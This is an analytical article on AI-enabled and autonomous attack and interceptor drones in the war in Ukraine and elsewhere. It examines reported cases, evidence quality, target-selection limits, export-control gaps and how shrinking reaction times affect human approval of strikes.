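The drone's log would be the best evidence, but the attack tends to destroy it, and a drone with no link won't have transmitted a copy. Mako warns that these weapons may leave few operator logs or video feeds, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny. An army could easily keep launch records of the settings it loaded into every drone, and these would survive the explosion, but outsiders would still depend on the army to release them.

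### The Kargu-2 in Libya

A much-cited earlier case has the same problem. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts reported on fighting in Libya a year before, when the Tripoli government's forces were driving back troops commanded by Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones and lethal autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating soldiers and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge into its target. The panel said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

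The panel did not identify anyone whom a Kargu-2 had killed, or show that any particular drone was choosing its own targets when it struck. The passage could describe either what happened or what the weapon could do. Many news stories in the following months nevertheless said that a drone had killed a person on its own for the first time. STM, the manufacturer, had advertised the drone's autonomous abilities, but its chief executive said after the report that the Kargu-2 could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button.

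Whether the drone chose its target remained unresolved partly because the panel's job was to monitor the arms embargo on Libya. The wreck was excellent evidence for that purpose because it showed that a Turkish weapon had reached the country. The delivery would have broken the embargo regardless of who chose the target. By the time wider interest in that question arose, the fighting was more than a year old. Nobody has published a log, the software's settings or an operator's testimony.

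If the Bakhmut test was a first, it was because the drones targeted people. Lrytas cites reports from 2023 that Ukrainian drones were already finding and attacking vehicles by themselves, with no confirmed deaths at the time. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch.

### A Swedish drone on a test range

A much better documented case is a January 2026 trial in Sweden, where the target was an armoured engineering vehicle on a test range. Most of the press coverage came in September, some of it on the day of Zelenskyy's speech. The drone was the ALMA, a cheap attack drone from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors. Its software came from Scaleout Systems, which researchers at Uppsala University founded in 2018 to bring machine learning to trucks. Scaleout joined DIANA, NATO's programme for defence start-ups,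 in 2025, according to 24 Канал.

InternetUA says the drone detected several objects, ranked the engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and released an explosive. People had set the mission and its limits, and someone pressed a button to start it. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, stresses that the drone relied on a map drawn by a human. A pilot stood by with a working connection throughout but never had to use it.

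The machine in the trial selected the target, which makes it an autonomous weapon system, but a human was on the loop and could intervene. At Bakhmut, by Kokhanovskyy's account, nobody could have intervened. Ranking targets is also harder for software than attacking everything, because it has to compare objects and leave some alone. The trial shows that a small onboard computer can do this at least once, on a range where somebody had arranged the objects and no civilians could walk in.

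In the company's demonstration, the screen showed an identification probability of 89% and the release was automatic, according to Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026). If that figure is accurate, about one such release in nine would be aimed at something the software had misidentified. The error rate could well be higher in combat, because recognition software often gives probabilities that are too high when a scene differs from its training images. People must choose the probability required before the software releases a weapon, and this is perhaps one of the most important choices they make. A higher threshold reduces the number of attacks on civilian vehicles, such as farmers' trucks, but also allows more tanks to escape.

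BAE didn't mention the strike in its press release about the three-day event. The omission is hard to interpret because about 20 companies were showing their products there.

Other Nordic systems leave target selection to people even though the software could do more. The Norwegian army has received swarm drones that can search an area for enemy targets, and the operator then decides what to do, according to *The Army has received its first swarm drones*, an article by Norway's defence research institute, FFI. The Danish company Nordic Wing, which is selling attack drones to Sweden, told Nordic Defence Sector that a person always confirms the target. Its drones destroy themselves in the air if they can't acquire the target or lose their radio link for a prolonged period, whereas the drones near Bakhmut were meant to attack without a link.

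### Limits of place, time and target type

A person who sets limits for an autonomous drone makes part of the decision in advance. If they allow it to attack only tanks, within a marked area, for 20 minutes, they have decided that it may attack any tank there during that time. How much control this gives them depends on how well they know what will be in the area.

The limits work mainly by reducing how many things the drone can get wrong. Take the same error rate as for the drone on the busy road, one civilian vehicle in 200, and suppose that six civilian vehicles an hour drive through the box:

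| Search | Civilian vehicles it meets | Chance of at least one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 hours | 12 | 6% |
| 2 hours, in an area with ten times the traffic | 120 | 45% |

The software is the same in all three rows. A commander can make a mediocre recognition system fairly safe by keeping the search short and the search area small, or make a good system dangerous by failing to do so.

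Near Bakhmut, the drones were apparently to attack any type of target they found. The software could not recognise civilians and spare them, so their safety depended entirely on where and when the drones were used, and so on the unit being right that only Russian soldiers would be there. The craigssmith newsletter post *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* calls this a "geofenced kill zone", meaning an area, bounded in software, where the drones may kill. The unit's belief might be reasonable for a strip of no man's land that a reconnaissance drone has just watched, but it would be reckless for a town where some residents had stayed.

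A geographic limit also works only if the drone knows where it is. A drone whose satellite navigation is jammed has to work out its position from its own sensors. If its estimate drifts by one metre a second, uncorrected, it will be off by 600 metres after a ten-minute flight. At the front, that may be enough to put the drone over its own side's trenches while it is set to attack everything. The limit is therefore least reliable under heavy jamming, which is when an army most wants an autonomous drone.

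A time limit is easier to enforce, because a clock works without a signal and a small quadcopter's battery soon runs out anyway. Larger drones that can fly for hours need a deliberate cut-off.

A limit on target type is only as reliable as the software that recognises the targets, and that software may change quickly. 24 Канал reports that a Scaleout model trained in the desert can be adapted to a city within a day. This is useful to an army, but it makes a test of one version a weaker guide to how the next will perform. Some target types are much easier to define than others. The Harpy looks for radar signals, and few people other than air defence radar operators emit anything similar. Human figures are among the hardest targets to define, because soldiers and civilians have the same shape.

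### A soldier who surrenders inside the area

Suppose a unit knows that only enemy soldiers are inside the area it has chosen. It launches a drone that may attack soldiers there for the next 20 minutes. Five minutes later, one of the soldiers drops his rifle, climbs out of his trench and raises his hands. The law of war forbids attacking him from that moment on.

He is still inside the set area, the time limit hasn't passed, and he is still wearing an enemy uniform. The drone can therefore keep to all three limits and still kill someone it must not kill. Better maps or more accurate detection of soldiers wouldn't help, because the unit was right about him when it launched the drone. He changed his status after the launch, and limits set in advance can't account for that.

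A drone pilot can accept a surrender. In May 2023, a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to give up, and its crew stopped attacking and led him to their lines. An autonomous drone with a human on the loop could allow the same thing if the link held and the person watching noticed in time, but nobody was watching the drones that Kokhanovskyy described.

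Azhnyuk's comparison with artillery fits the Bakhmut drones less well than it fits a drone like the Lupynis. A soldier who raises his hands while a shell is in the air may die anyway, but the shell is in the air for perhaps half a minute, as is a Lupynis after it locks on. The Bakhmut drones flew for about ten minutes before they began to search, at least 20 times as long. Because they search for targets, which a shell doesn't do, they may also find a soldier because he has left cover and is standing in the open with his arms up.

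Programmers could try to train the software to recognise surrender. Raised hands or a white cloth may be recognisable in daylight at close range. But a wounded man may be unable to lift his arms, thermal cameras show a white cloth poorly, and soldiers who weren't surrendering would soon learn to raise an arm to turn the drone away. An army that noticed this would be tempted to switch the function off.

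Restricting the drone to vehicles helps more. It protects soldiers who surrender on foot, unless they are next to a vehicle, but not a tank crew that has decided to surrender and is still inside. It also rules out attacks on individual soldiers, the kind that made the Bakhmut test newsworthy. An army that wants drones to hunt individual soldiers beyond any pilot's reach has no equally effective safeguard. Shortening the search makes it less likely that someone will surrender during it, but if someone does, the drone will probably attack him.

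## Russia's AI-enabled attack drones

Russia is also using AI-enabled drones against Ukraine. NPR mentioned them in its October story but didn't describe what the AI does. Most of the public evidence of what it does comes from wreckage, which Ukrainian intelligence officers or specialists usually examined.

The Nvidia Jetson Orin has been found repeatedly in the wreckage of Russian attack drones. It is a computer small enough for a robot or a drone, costs a few hundred dollars, and can run image recognition on board. A drone can use it to navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures, to track a target that a pilot has picked, or to pick the target itself. Finding the module in a wreck doesn't reveal which of these it was used for.

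### The Molniya and the Lancet hold a target

The Molniya is a small winged drone made of foam and plywood. Volunteers first built it in garages, and it reached the front by May 2024, before the Russian state paid for mass production. It originally cost about $300, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, an April 2026 report by Kateryna Bondar. The twin-engined Molniya-2 can fly up to 80 kilometres.

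Every mass-produced Molniya has basic machine vision for the end of its flight. The operator locks on to a target, and the drone continues by itself if the signal fails. The software tracks a moving object that stands out from the background but cannot identify it, so it is simpler than the Lupynis module, which recognises vehicles.

The Lancet, a more sophisticated Russian attack drone, costs about $50,000. One of its operators said in an interview that after choosing a target, he can switch on an AI feature called "Ira" for the final approach, and that it "takes over and does the job". His account is valuable because it comes from the Russian side. The manufacturer, ZALA Aero, has also credited Lancets with hitting fast Ukrainian sea drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied the video told CSIS that the drone's movements looked more like those of a human pilot. Their opinion is more credible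 because they had no obvious reason to play down Russian AI.

### The V2U probably chooses its own

Ukraine's defence intelligence agency disclosed the V2U drone in June 2025, when Russian forces were using it on the Sumy front in the north-east. The agency said the drone's key feature is its ability to search for and select targets autonomously (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). It carries a warhead of about three kilograms, and the battery version flies 40 to 60 kilometres.

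The evidence became stronger later that year. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July carried mobile network modems, so an operator could have communicated with them. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other communication link. CSIS concluded that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

Without a modem, the V2U can't be flown by a remote pilot, but its target could still be chosen before launch. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* points out that the camera and computer can also be used to navigate from images loaded before the flight. Better evidence that the drone selects its own targets is that it reportedly runs a neural network trained to recognise vehicles, infrastructure and human activity, which it would hardly need just to reach a fixed point. This claim comes from CSIS, which itself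 says "reportedly" and relies heavily on Ukrainian technical analysis for its account of the V2U.

In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as a decision by the drones, but the incident is hard to interpret. It happened before the modems disappeared, and if those seven had modems like the ones recovered in June and July, an operator could have seen the crowd and redirected them. It is also unclear how anyone on the Ukrainian side would know their planned route.

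The drones have distinctive markings painted on their wings, which they may use to recognise one another when six or seven fly in formation. CSIS inferred this and can't confirm it. Some caution is sensible because another Russian manufacturer, Kronshtadt, had been promoting drone swarms since 2021, and CSIS found no sign that anyone had used them in combat.

### The attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

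The Molniya that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 was an experimental version with a Jetson Orin computer. Its operators programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station and then select its exact target there, most likely propane tanks. Kramer reported this in the New York Times in August (*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*), relying on drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team.

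The drone was one of about six flying together, none of which transmitted a radio signal, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Its unencrypted computer held the terrain images it used to stay on course and recognition code that investigators could read. The code is better evidence of target selection than any public information about the V2U.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. In July, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist and government adviser, described a similar Molniya that had only a camera and a computer, which he had previously seen only on the V2U. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* noted that no independent laboratory had confirmed which chip it contained. A month later, the New York Times reported that its reporters had photographed the modules in two wrecks and that Nvidia had confirmed they were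 Jetson Orins. The analysis of the code still comes from the Ukrainian side, and Meduza pointed out that the New York Times article doesn't show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people.

Bondar told the newspaper that the Nvidia module was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The code seems to be better proof, since she had cautioned in her report that such components don't by themselves confirm autonomy.

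The drone counts as an autonomous weapon system because its software chose the particular object to hit. The drones near Bakhmut could apparently attack whatever they found, but here somebody had already chosen a petrol station in a city, and the software only had to pick out a tank. The drone couldn't get around a building near the station and exploded beside it without reaching the tank, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The human choice of a petrol station probably mattered more to the victims than the software's choice of a tank, because a drone flying to ordinary coordinates could also have killed them.

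Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Her April report had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U. Both statements can be true if those people were injured, or if nobody had documented how they died.

Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Local air defence officials told Kramer that the drones had targeted petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres, and that it was unclear why. Pumps and tanks look much the same everywhere and don't move, so they may be easy test targets. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the fatal drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

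### Geran drones gained human operators first

The Geran is Russia's version of the Shahed, and over the last three years it has mostly moved towards more human control. Early models flew a preset route to fixed coordinates, and operators could not contact them in flight. A Geran found in November 2023 had a phone modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail. By early 2026, Gerans of every series carried radios that relay signals from one drone to the next, according to the September 2026 CSIS study *From Shahed to Geran*. If the drone also has a camera, an operator in Russia can watch live video, look for a target and redirect the drone.

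Bondar wrote in *Inside Russia's plan to build autonomous drone swarms* that Ukrainian military sources were telling Western media about AI in these drones as early as December 2024. In 2025, a Ukrainian military official described a variant called the MS001 as a "digital predator" that identifies targets on its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field testing deadly next gen AI drone powered by Nvidia*.

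In June 2025, Ukrainian specialists found a Jetson Orin computer in a Shahed with a camera and a video guidance system. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) says the computer compared objects in the picture with stored models, to allow terminal guidance or automatic target selection. A list of parts can't show which. An operator with a working video link can choose the target himself, but the relay network needs enough drones flying near one another, so automatic target selection would be more useful on a Geran that has become separated from the others.

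On 12 August 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) reported two other finds. One was a Chinese camera from a Geran-4, a model that CSIS says has built-in computer vision. The other was a radar seeker that Russia has begun fitting to the Geran-2 so that it can detect and attack air defence radars. A drone with such a seeker might choose its own target without recognising images, much as the Israeli Harpy does. Counting only Nvidia computers would miss this kind of autonomy.

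The newest reports concern the jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5. Beskrestnov said in October that both could now navigate by matching the ground below to stored images, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation*. *РФ атакувала Україну "Геранню-5" з оптичною навігацією* (Костенко, 2026) reported later that month that Russia had attacked with a Geran-5 of this kind. Optical navigation lets the drone navigate despite satellite jamming, but it only guides the drone to a location that people have chosen.

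On 3 December the analyst Oleh Katkov discussed the Geran-5 on the Ukrainian television channel 24 Канал. *Ориентируются без GPS и атакуют гражданские объекты*, the channel's write-up, says that Russia has begun using the Geran-5 with "combat artificial intelligence" against civilian sites. This may mean that the drone now selects targets, or it may be a grander term for the navigation that Beskrestnov had described. The second reading seems safer until someone examines the software from a wreck.

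### How many there are

In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that Russia and Ukraine were increasingly using AI but that neither was yet fielding AI drones at scale. Whether that is still true depends on what the AI in the drones is used for.

Figures for Russian drones are patchy. Respublica's *How Russian Drone Developers Outpace the West* (2025) gives launches of Geran and Shahed drones and includes the Ukrainian air force's monthly totals for long-range attack drones. The National Security Journal repeats a Ukrainian intelligence estimate of FPV production, so that figure is third-hand. The figures for the Molniya-2 and the Lancet come from CSIS.

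| Drone | Reported number | Share with AI | What the AI appears to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geran/Shahed | nearly 50,000 launched from 2022 to December 2025 | unknown | navigate; hold or possibly choose a target |
| All long-range attack drones | 2,599 launched in January 2025, 5,438 in June 2025 | unknown | varies by model |
| Molniya-2 | about 2,200 launched in September 2025 | all, at a basic level | hold a target |
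| Lancet | about 400 launched in September 2025 | unknown | help with the final approach |
| FPV drones | up to 7.3 million made in 2026 | unknown | varies by model |
| V2U | no public total | all, as far as is known | probably choose a target |
| Experimental Molniya | no public total; about six in the fatal attack | all | choose a target within a set place |

If September 2025 was a typical month, Russia launches about 26,000 Molniya-2s a year, all of which can stay locked on a target after losing contact with their pilot. That is far fewer than the millions of FPV drones, but it is still large-scale use, so the institute's judgement is out of date for terminal guidance. That judgement still seems right for target selection, since Meduza wrote in August 2026 that machine vision was in large-scale use only for locking on to targets an operator had already chosen.

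Price is unlikely to prevent wider use of AI-enabled drones. Adding a Jetson Orin would roughly double the cost of a basic $300 Molniya, but the drone would still cost less than 2% as much as a Lancet. Reliability may be the bigger obstacle, since some of the test drones in Zaporizhzhia failed to explode and one flew into a wall.

### How the chips reach Russia

Export controls have not cut off the supply. In August 2026, Ukrainian intelligence reported a Jetson Orin module in Russia's new S-71M cruise missile, saying only that it "may indicate" the use of AI. According to The Insider, the module's markings show that it was made in March 2025, well after the West imposed sweeping restrictions, so Russia was not just using up old stock.

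Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it doesn't sell the modules in Russia and would cut off any distributor that broke US export rules. But it says it can't track each device once resellers have it. China and Hong Kong are the main route. Ukrainian authorities estimate that about 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China.

Most of the important electronics in these drones are American. In a Ukrainian database of parts from recovered drones, CSIS identified 705 that could support AI. US companies accounted for about 69% of the memory, 57% of the processors and 38% of the sensors, and Chinese companies for less than 9% of the total. Militarnyi's *Geran-4’s On-Board Computer* (2026) found that more than three-quarters of the parts in that computer came from American firms. Most parts in the V2U as a whole, however, are Chinese, including the motor and the circuit board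 that holds the Nvidia module, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*. China could easily replace a motor, but would probably take longer to replace the AI computer with an equally good one.

Export controls should in principle slow target selection more than they slow terminal guidance. The Molniya's simple tracker needs little computing power, whereas recognising many kinds of object in real time works best on a graphics processor like the Jetson's. But a thousand Jetson modules cost well under a million dollars and would fit in a car, so a smuggler needs only a few willing resellers. Russia also gets the much larger machines that train neural networks. CSIS cites reports from 2024 that Indian companies had sent Russia servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips.

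### Reactions in Russia

Life.ru, a news site that receives money from Russia's digital development ministry, reported Zelenskyy's warning on 24 September 2026, the day after the speech. It quoted the key sentence, including the qualification that people would still be deciding too, and didn't dispute it. For context, it added only Ukraine's planned anti-drone lasers and the growing use of drones and robots. It didn't mention that Russia was testing drones that choose their own targets. Lenta.ru also reported his follow-up post about ending the war. Such coverage does Moscow little harm, because readers see the Ukrainian president asking for peace and learn nothing about Russian weapons.

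The Kremlin had made military AI a priority well before Zelenskyy's speech. According to CSIS, Vladimir Putin told his Military-Industrial Commission in April 2025 that AI would define the future of Russian weapons, and he pressed for Russian-made AI in automated command systems. Russian officials have also argued for minimal restrictions on fully autonomous weapons, so Russia is unlikely to slow down at Ukraine's request.

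## Interceptor drones and the shrinking time for human approval

The first Shaheds that Russia launched at Ukraine flew at about 185 km/h (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia’s first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h*). Soldiers could hit them with heavy machine guns, and from 2025 Ukrainian pilots could catch them with interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in the air. Russia then added jet engines, and the jet versions can reach 600 km/h, Culverwell (2026) reported at the end of August in *Ukraine tests interceptors to down Russian jet-powered Shaheds*. At that speed a person has much less time to look at a target and decide whether to attack it. Air defence is therefore probably the first area where an army will routinely let machines attack by themselves.

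### Jet drones and interceptors in autumn 2026

A Ukrainian air force commander estimated that 15 to 20% of the Shaheds Russia launched in April 2026 had jet engines, according to *As Russia deploys jet-powered Shaheds, companies turn to faster interceptor drones* (Bryan-Low, 2026). The radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov counted 1,500 jet drones in July and 2,500 in August, before the month had quite ended. On 2 October, *Ukraine aims to produce up to 400 interceptor drones* (Taradiuk, 2026) reported Zelenskyy's figure of about 500 drones in the past day, half of them jet-powered. At that rate, a month would bring 7,500 jet drones, three times the August count, though he may well have chosen an unusually heavy day.

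Ukraine shoots down too few of Russia's jet drones. Zelenskyy put the share at 57% in late September, and Mukhina (2026) put it at about 55% two weeks later in *Russia is building jet drones that fly 800 kilometers per hour*. The air force did much better in one daytime raid, when it stopped 146 jet drones, or 84%, according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). That count includes drones that Ukraine jammed, so it may not be comparable with the other figures.

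Fighter aircraft seem to account for most of the Russian jet drones that Ukraine shoots down. *Over half of Russian jet-powered drones downed by Ukraine's aircraft, Zelensky says* (Fornusek, 2026) reports that Zelenskyy told journalists warplanes bring down 55 to 60% of the jet drones Russia launches. He probably meant 55 to 60% of the ones Ukraine shoots down, because otherwise interceptors and guns would have hit almost nothing. On that reading, out of every 100 jet drones, aircraft shoot down about 33, other defenses shoot down about 24, and 43 escape. Relying on aircraft is risky, since about half of Ukraine's F-16s were in Europe for maintenance in early October and the rest were short of missiles.

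The fastest Ukrainian interceptors typically reach 300 to 400 km/h, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Jet-powered drones outpace Ukrainian defenses*. SkyFall, a large Ukrainian drone maker, told Reuters that its new P1-SUN JetKiller reaches 370 km/h, compared with 310 km/h for the ordinary P1-SUN. General Cherry, another Ukrainian maker, said a new version of its Bullet could exceed 400 km/h and that it hoped to reach 500. However, eight makers declared their interceptors ready last winter, and combat then showed that speed alone couldn't catch a jet-powered drone, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Combat shows speed alone can’t catch Russia’s jet-powered drones*.

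Zelenskyy said in October that Ukraine was testing five fast interceptors. He expected production of one to reach about 400 units by the end of the month, with the other four still on trial. At one interceptor per jet drone, 400 would last less than two days at the rate he had just described. By comparison, SkyFall says it can build 50,000 ordinary interceptors a month. Vivdych (2026) argued in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* that the jets threaten the cheap layer of Ukraine's air defence. The faster replacements need engines that Ukraine mostly imports. Vladimir Putin said in September that Kyiv had no "antidote". According to Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026), Ukraine can already shoot the jets down, but doing so at scale could cost billions. The jets also lack the older Geran's main advantage, its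 low price.

Slow interceptors sometimes hit jet drones. By early October the JetKiller had destroyed its second Geran-5, according to Militarnyi's *Lasar’s Group Used P1-SUN JetKiller to Destroy Russian Geran-5* (2026). An instructor interviewed for LB.ua's *Drone itself is just ammunition* (2026) said that jet drones slow down when they manoeuvre and fly in circles when jamming makes them lose control.

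### What five seconds of checking costs

If a person needs five seconds to look at a target, decide and press a button, a drone flying at 500 km/h travels 694 metres in that time. At the reported 600 km/h, it travels 833 metres.

| Drone speed | Metres per second | Distance covered in 5 seconds | Time to cross 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 km/h (first Shaheds) | 51 | 257 m | 195 s |
| 500 km/h (jets in July 2026) | 139 | 694 m | 72 s |
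| 600 km/h (jets in August 2026) | 167 | 833 m | 60 s |
| 800 km/h (next generation) | 222 | 1,111 m | 45 s |
| 1,000 km/h (possible top speed of the newest) | 278 | 1,389 m | 36 s |

If radar detects a drone 10 km away, defenders have time for a five-second check even if the drone is flying at 1,000 km/h. That check is harder to fit in at short range, where guns and interceptors operate. Faster drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile machine-gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to *Ukraine’s new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026). A five-second check that used to leave a crew about 55 seconds to aim and fire may now leave only one second.

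Speed explains only part of that drop, because 600 km/h is a little over three times 185 km/h and would still leave the crew about 18 seconds. Height probably explains much of the rest, since a gun can reach less of a drone's path when the drone passes high overhead. The jets can fly at 7 to 10 km, a member of parliament's defence committee said in NV's *Russian jet Shaheds fly too high for short-range air defenses* (2026). At that height they are out of a machine gun's range, so deciding to fire sooner wouldn't help.

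An interceptor drone that is slower than its target has to meet it from ahead or from the side, and when they meet head-on, their speeds add up. One crew told LB.ua that with their previous drone, they had to start looking for the target on the screen from about 200 metres away. The AI on SkyFall's P1-SUN Long can detect a target at up to 800 metres, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils long-range AI interceptor drone, NYT reports* (2026).

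| Encounter | Closing speed | Time left from 200 m | Time left from 800 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 310 km/h interceptor chases a 185 km/h Shahed | 35 m/s | 5.8 s | 23 s |
| The same two meet head-on | 138 m/s | 1.5 s | 5.8 s |
| 370 km/h interceptor meets a 600 km/h jet head-on | 269 m/s | 0.7 s | 3.0 s |

There is ample time for the five-second check when the AI spots a Shahed during a chase, but none when the interceptor meets a jet head-on. If people are to keep approving attacks on jets, they will mostly have to decide from a mark on a radar screen, before the interceptor's camera has seen anything. They would still be in the loop, but would know less about the target when they decide.

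### An interception step by step

*AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (Low, 2026) is a repost of a New York Times report by Maria Varenikova, who watched SkyFall test the P1-SUN Long interceptor on a replica Shahed. The pilot flew the interceptor up, and the AI detected the replica long before he could have and marked it on his screen. He flew closer until the shape was clear, set the drone to follow it and let go of the controls. When the drone was near enough, he pressed a button to strike. SkyFall had trained the software on more than 10,000 videos of interceptions, and says its drones have made dozens of AI-assisted strikes since November 2025, among thousands of interceptions overall.

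A drone from the start-up MaXon leaves its operator less to do. The operator selects the target and orders the attack, and the drone then flies to the target, identifies it, tracks it and strikes, according to *Next-generation interceptors* from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, described this as "one click" in Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). The operator can still call off the attack, the company says in *Off the Trigger* (2026) from Tech Wars, a newsletter whose author discloses a tie to one of MaXon's suppliers. DroneXL (2026) reports two button presses. If the second comes after the drone has found its target, the operator has a real chance to check the target again, but neither Fedorov nor the ministry mentions such a check.

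The ministry says the system automates 95% of the interception cycle, but the choice of target falls entirely within the remaining 5%.

Merops is an American interceptor drone developed by Project Eagle, a venture involving former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Ukrainian crews have used it since May 2025, and the manufacturer gave Ukraine another 250 in September 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Dronefall* (2026). The US Army has also made it a program of record, a regular line in its plans, Newdick (2026) reported in *Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program Of Record*. A soldier training on Merops told LB.ua that it finds the target and locks on from far enough away to make the job 50% easier. The best Merops crew of 2026 destroyed 32 targets in one shift with 34 drones. But each drone costs about $15,000, and its speed, which InternetUA gives as over 175 miles (about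 280 km) an hour, is too low to chase jet drones.

| Step | P1-SUN Long | MaXon's interceptor | Merops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target to pursue | person | person | person |
| Fly towards it | person | machine | person, with machine help |
| Spot and recognise it | machine, then person | machine | machine |
| Follow it | machine, on the pilot's order | machine | machine |
| Order the strike | person | person, before the flight | not public |

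All three need people to start the attack. SkyFall says it is also testing interceptors that launch automatically when radar detects a target. If no person then had to approve the strike, such an interceptor would be an autonomous weapon system, and its use in 2027 would fulfil Zelenskyy's warning, though perhaps in its least frightening form.

One reason to go that far is the number of targets. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* pointed out that an attacker can send more targets a minute than an operator can engage. If 30 drones cross a sector in ten minutes, a pilot who needs five minutes of flying per interception can attack two of them. An operator who only approves interceptions, at five seconds each, can deal with all 30 in two and a half minutes, if he has enough interceptors. Automating the approval as well therefore adds little, because automating the flying already removes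 most of the bottleneck.

If all 30 Shaheds arrive within one minute, the operator has two seconds for each. DroneXL asked what happens to human approval in such an attack and noted that nobody had answered on the record. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, raised the same problem in AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026). He said that Ukraine keeps a human in the loop, but that AI systems could eventually work faster than people, who would then slow decisions down. Automation bias may become a problem sooner, because an operator who has just approved 30 Shaheds in a row is unlikely to check the next target carefully.

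### Attacking machines and attacking people

Many people who would never let a machine choose which soldier to kill would let it shoot down a Shahed drone. A Shahed has nobody on board who might be trying to surrender. Hitting a large bird or one of Ukraine's own drones by mistake usually costs the army only some money, while a delay may lead to deaths in the city below. Shaheds are also easier to recognise than enemy soldiers, who can look very much like friendly troops.

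The important line runs between targets with people inside and targets without. A tank is a machine too, and so is a fighter aircraft.

Navies accepted this kind of automation decades ago. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that American warships have carried since 1980, can find, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic. The Netherlands and the Soviet Union built similar guns. An anti-ship missile flying just below the speed of sound covers about 300 metres a second, and Phalanx is effective to about 1.5 km, so it has about five seconds to stop the missile, close to the six seconds a Ukrainian machine-gun crew may now have. A human stays on the loop, because a sailor watches the gun and can switch it off.

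Ships' guns are a good precedent for gun turrets, of which Ukraine is producing dozens, but a weaker one for interceptor drones, because a ship's gun covers only a small circle around the ship, usually over open water. *Intercepting targets at 350 km/h*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, lists a range of 40 km and a top speed of 350 km/h for LITAVR, another Ukrainian interceptor. At that speed, flying to the limit of its range takes almost seven minutes, and it may pass villages, roads and other aircraft on the way. According to the Kyiv Post, a person currently steers the drone during the flight and still controls its speed after the guidance has locked on.

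### Misidentified aircraft

Air defences have shot down crewed aircraft mistaken for missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot missile system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot's crew fired, killing both airmen. In January 2020 an Iranian air defence operator shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, mistaking it for a cruise missile. All 176 people on board died. An Iranian commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

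People approved both attacks, which shows how little human approval protects aircraft when the person deciding has only a few seconds and a mark on a screen. Faster drones are pushing Ukraine's operators towards that position. An interceptor with a good camera could even improve safety if it turned away on finding an airliner where the operator expected a Shahed, but it would need to work in all weather. The head of the project training Merops crews said that no camera had yet coped with bad weather.

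The risk of mistaking a crewed aircraft for a drone is lower in Ukraine than elsewhere, because it closed its skies to civilian flights in February 2022. But its F-16s hunt the same drones as its interceptors. A propeller Shahed flying at 185 km/h is hard to confuse with a fighter on radar, but a jet drone flying at 800 km/h and an altitude of 8 km moves much like one. Exporting interceptors increases the risk. American soldiers used Merops in Kuwait in July 2026, and airliners normally fly over the Gulf all day.

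### Debris over cities

Even if software recognises every Shahed correctly, an interceptor can still shoot one down above a block of flats. Without air resistance, a drone hit at 600 km/h and a height of 8 km would fall for about 40 seconds and land almost 7 km further on. Air resistance would shorten that distance, but the drone would still land a long way from where the interceptor struck it.

Letting an attack drone fly on is usually worse than intercepting it, since it will carry its explosive to its chosen target. The useful decision is where to intercept it, and a commander can make that decision in advance by marking the areas where interceptors should strike first. This protects people on the ground better than a hurried approval of each attack, because an operator with three seconds to decide won't have time to study the map.

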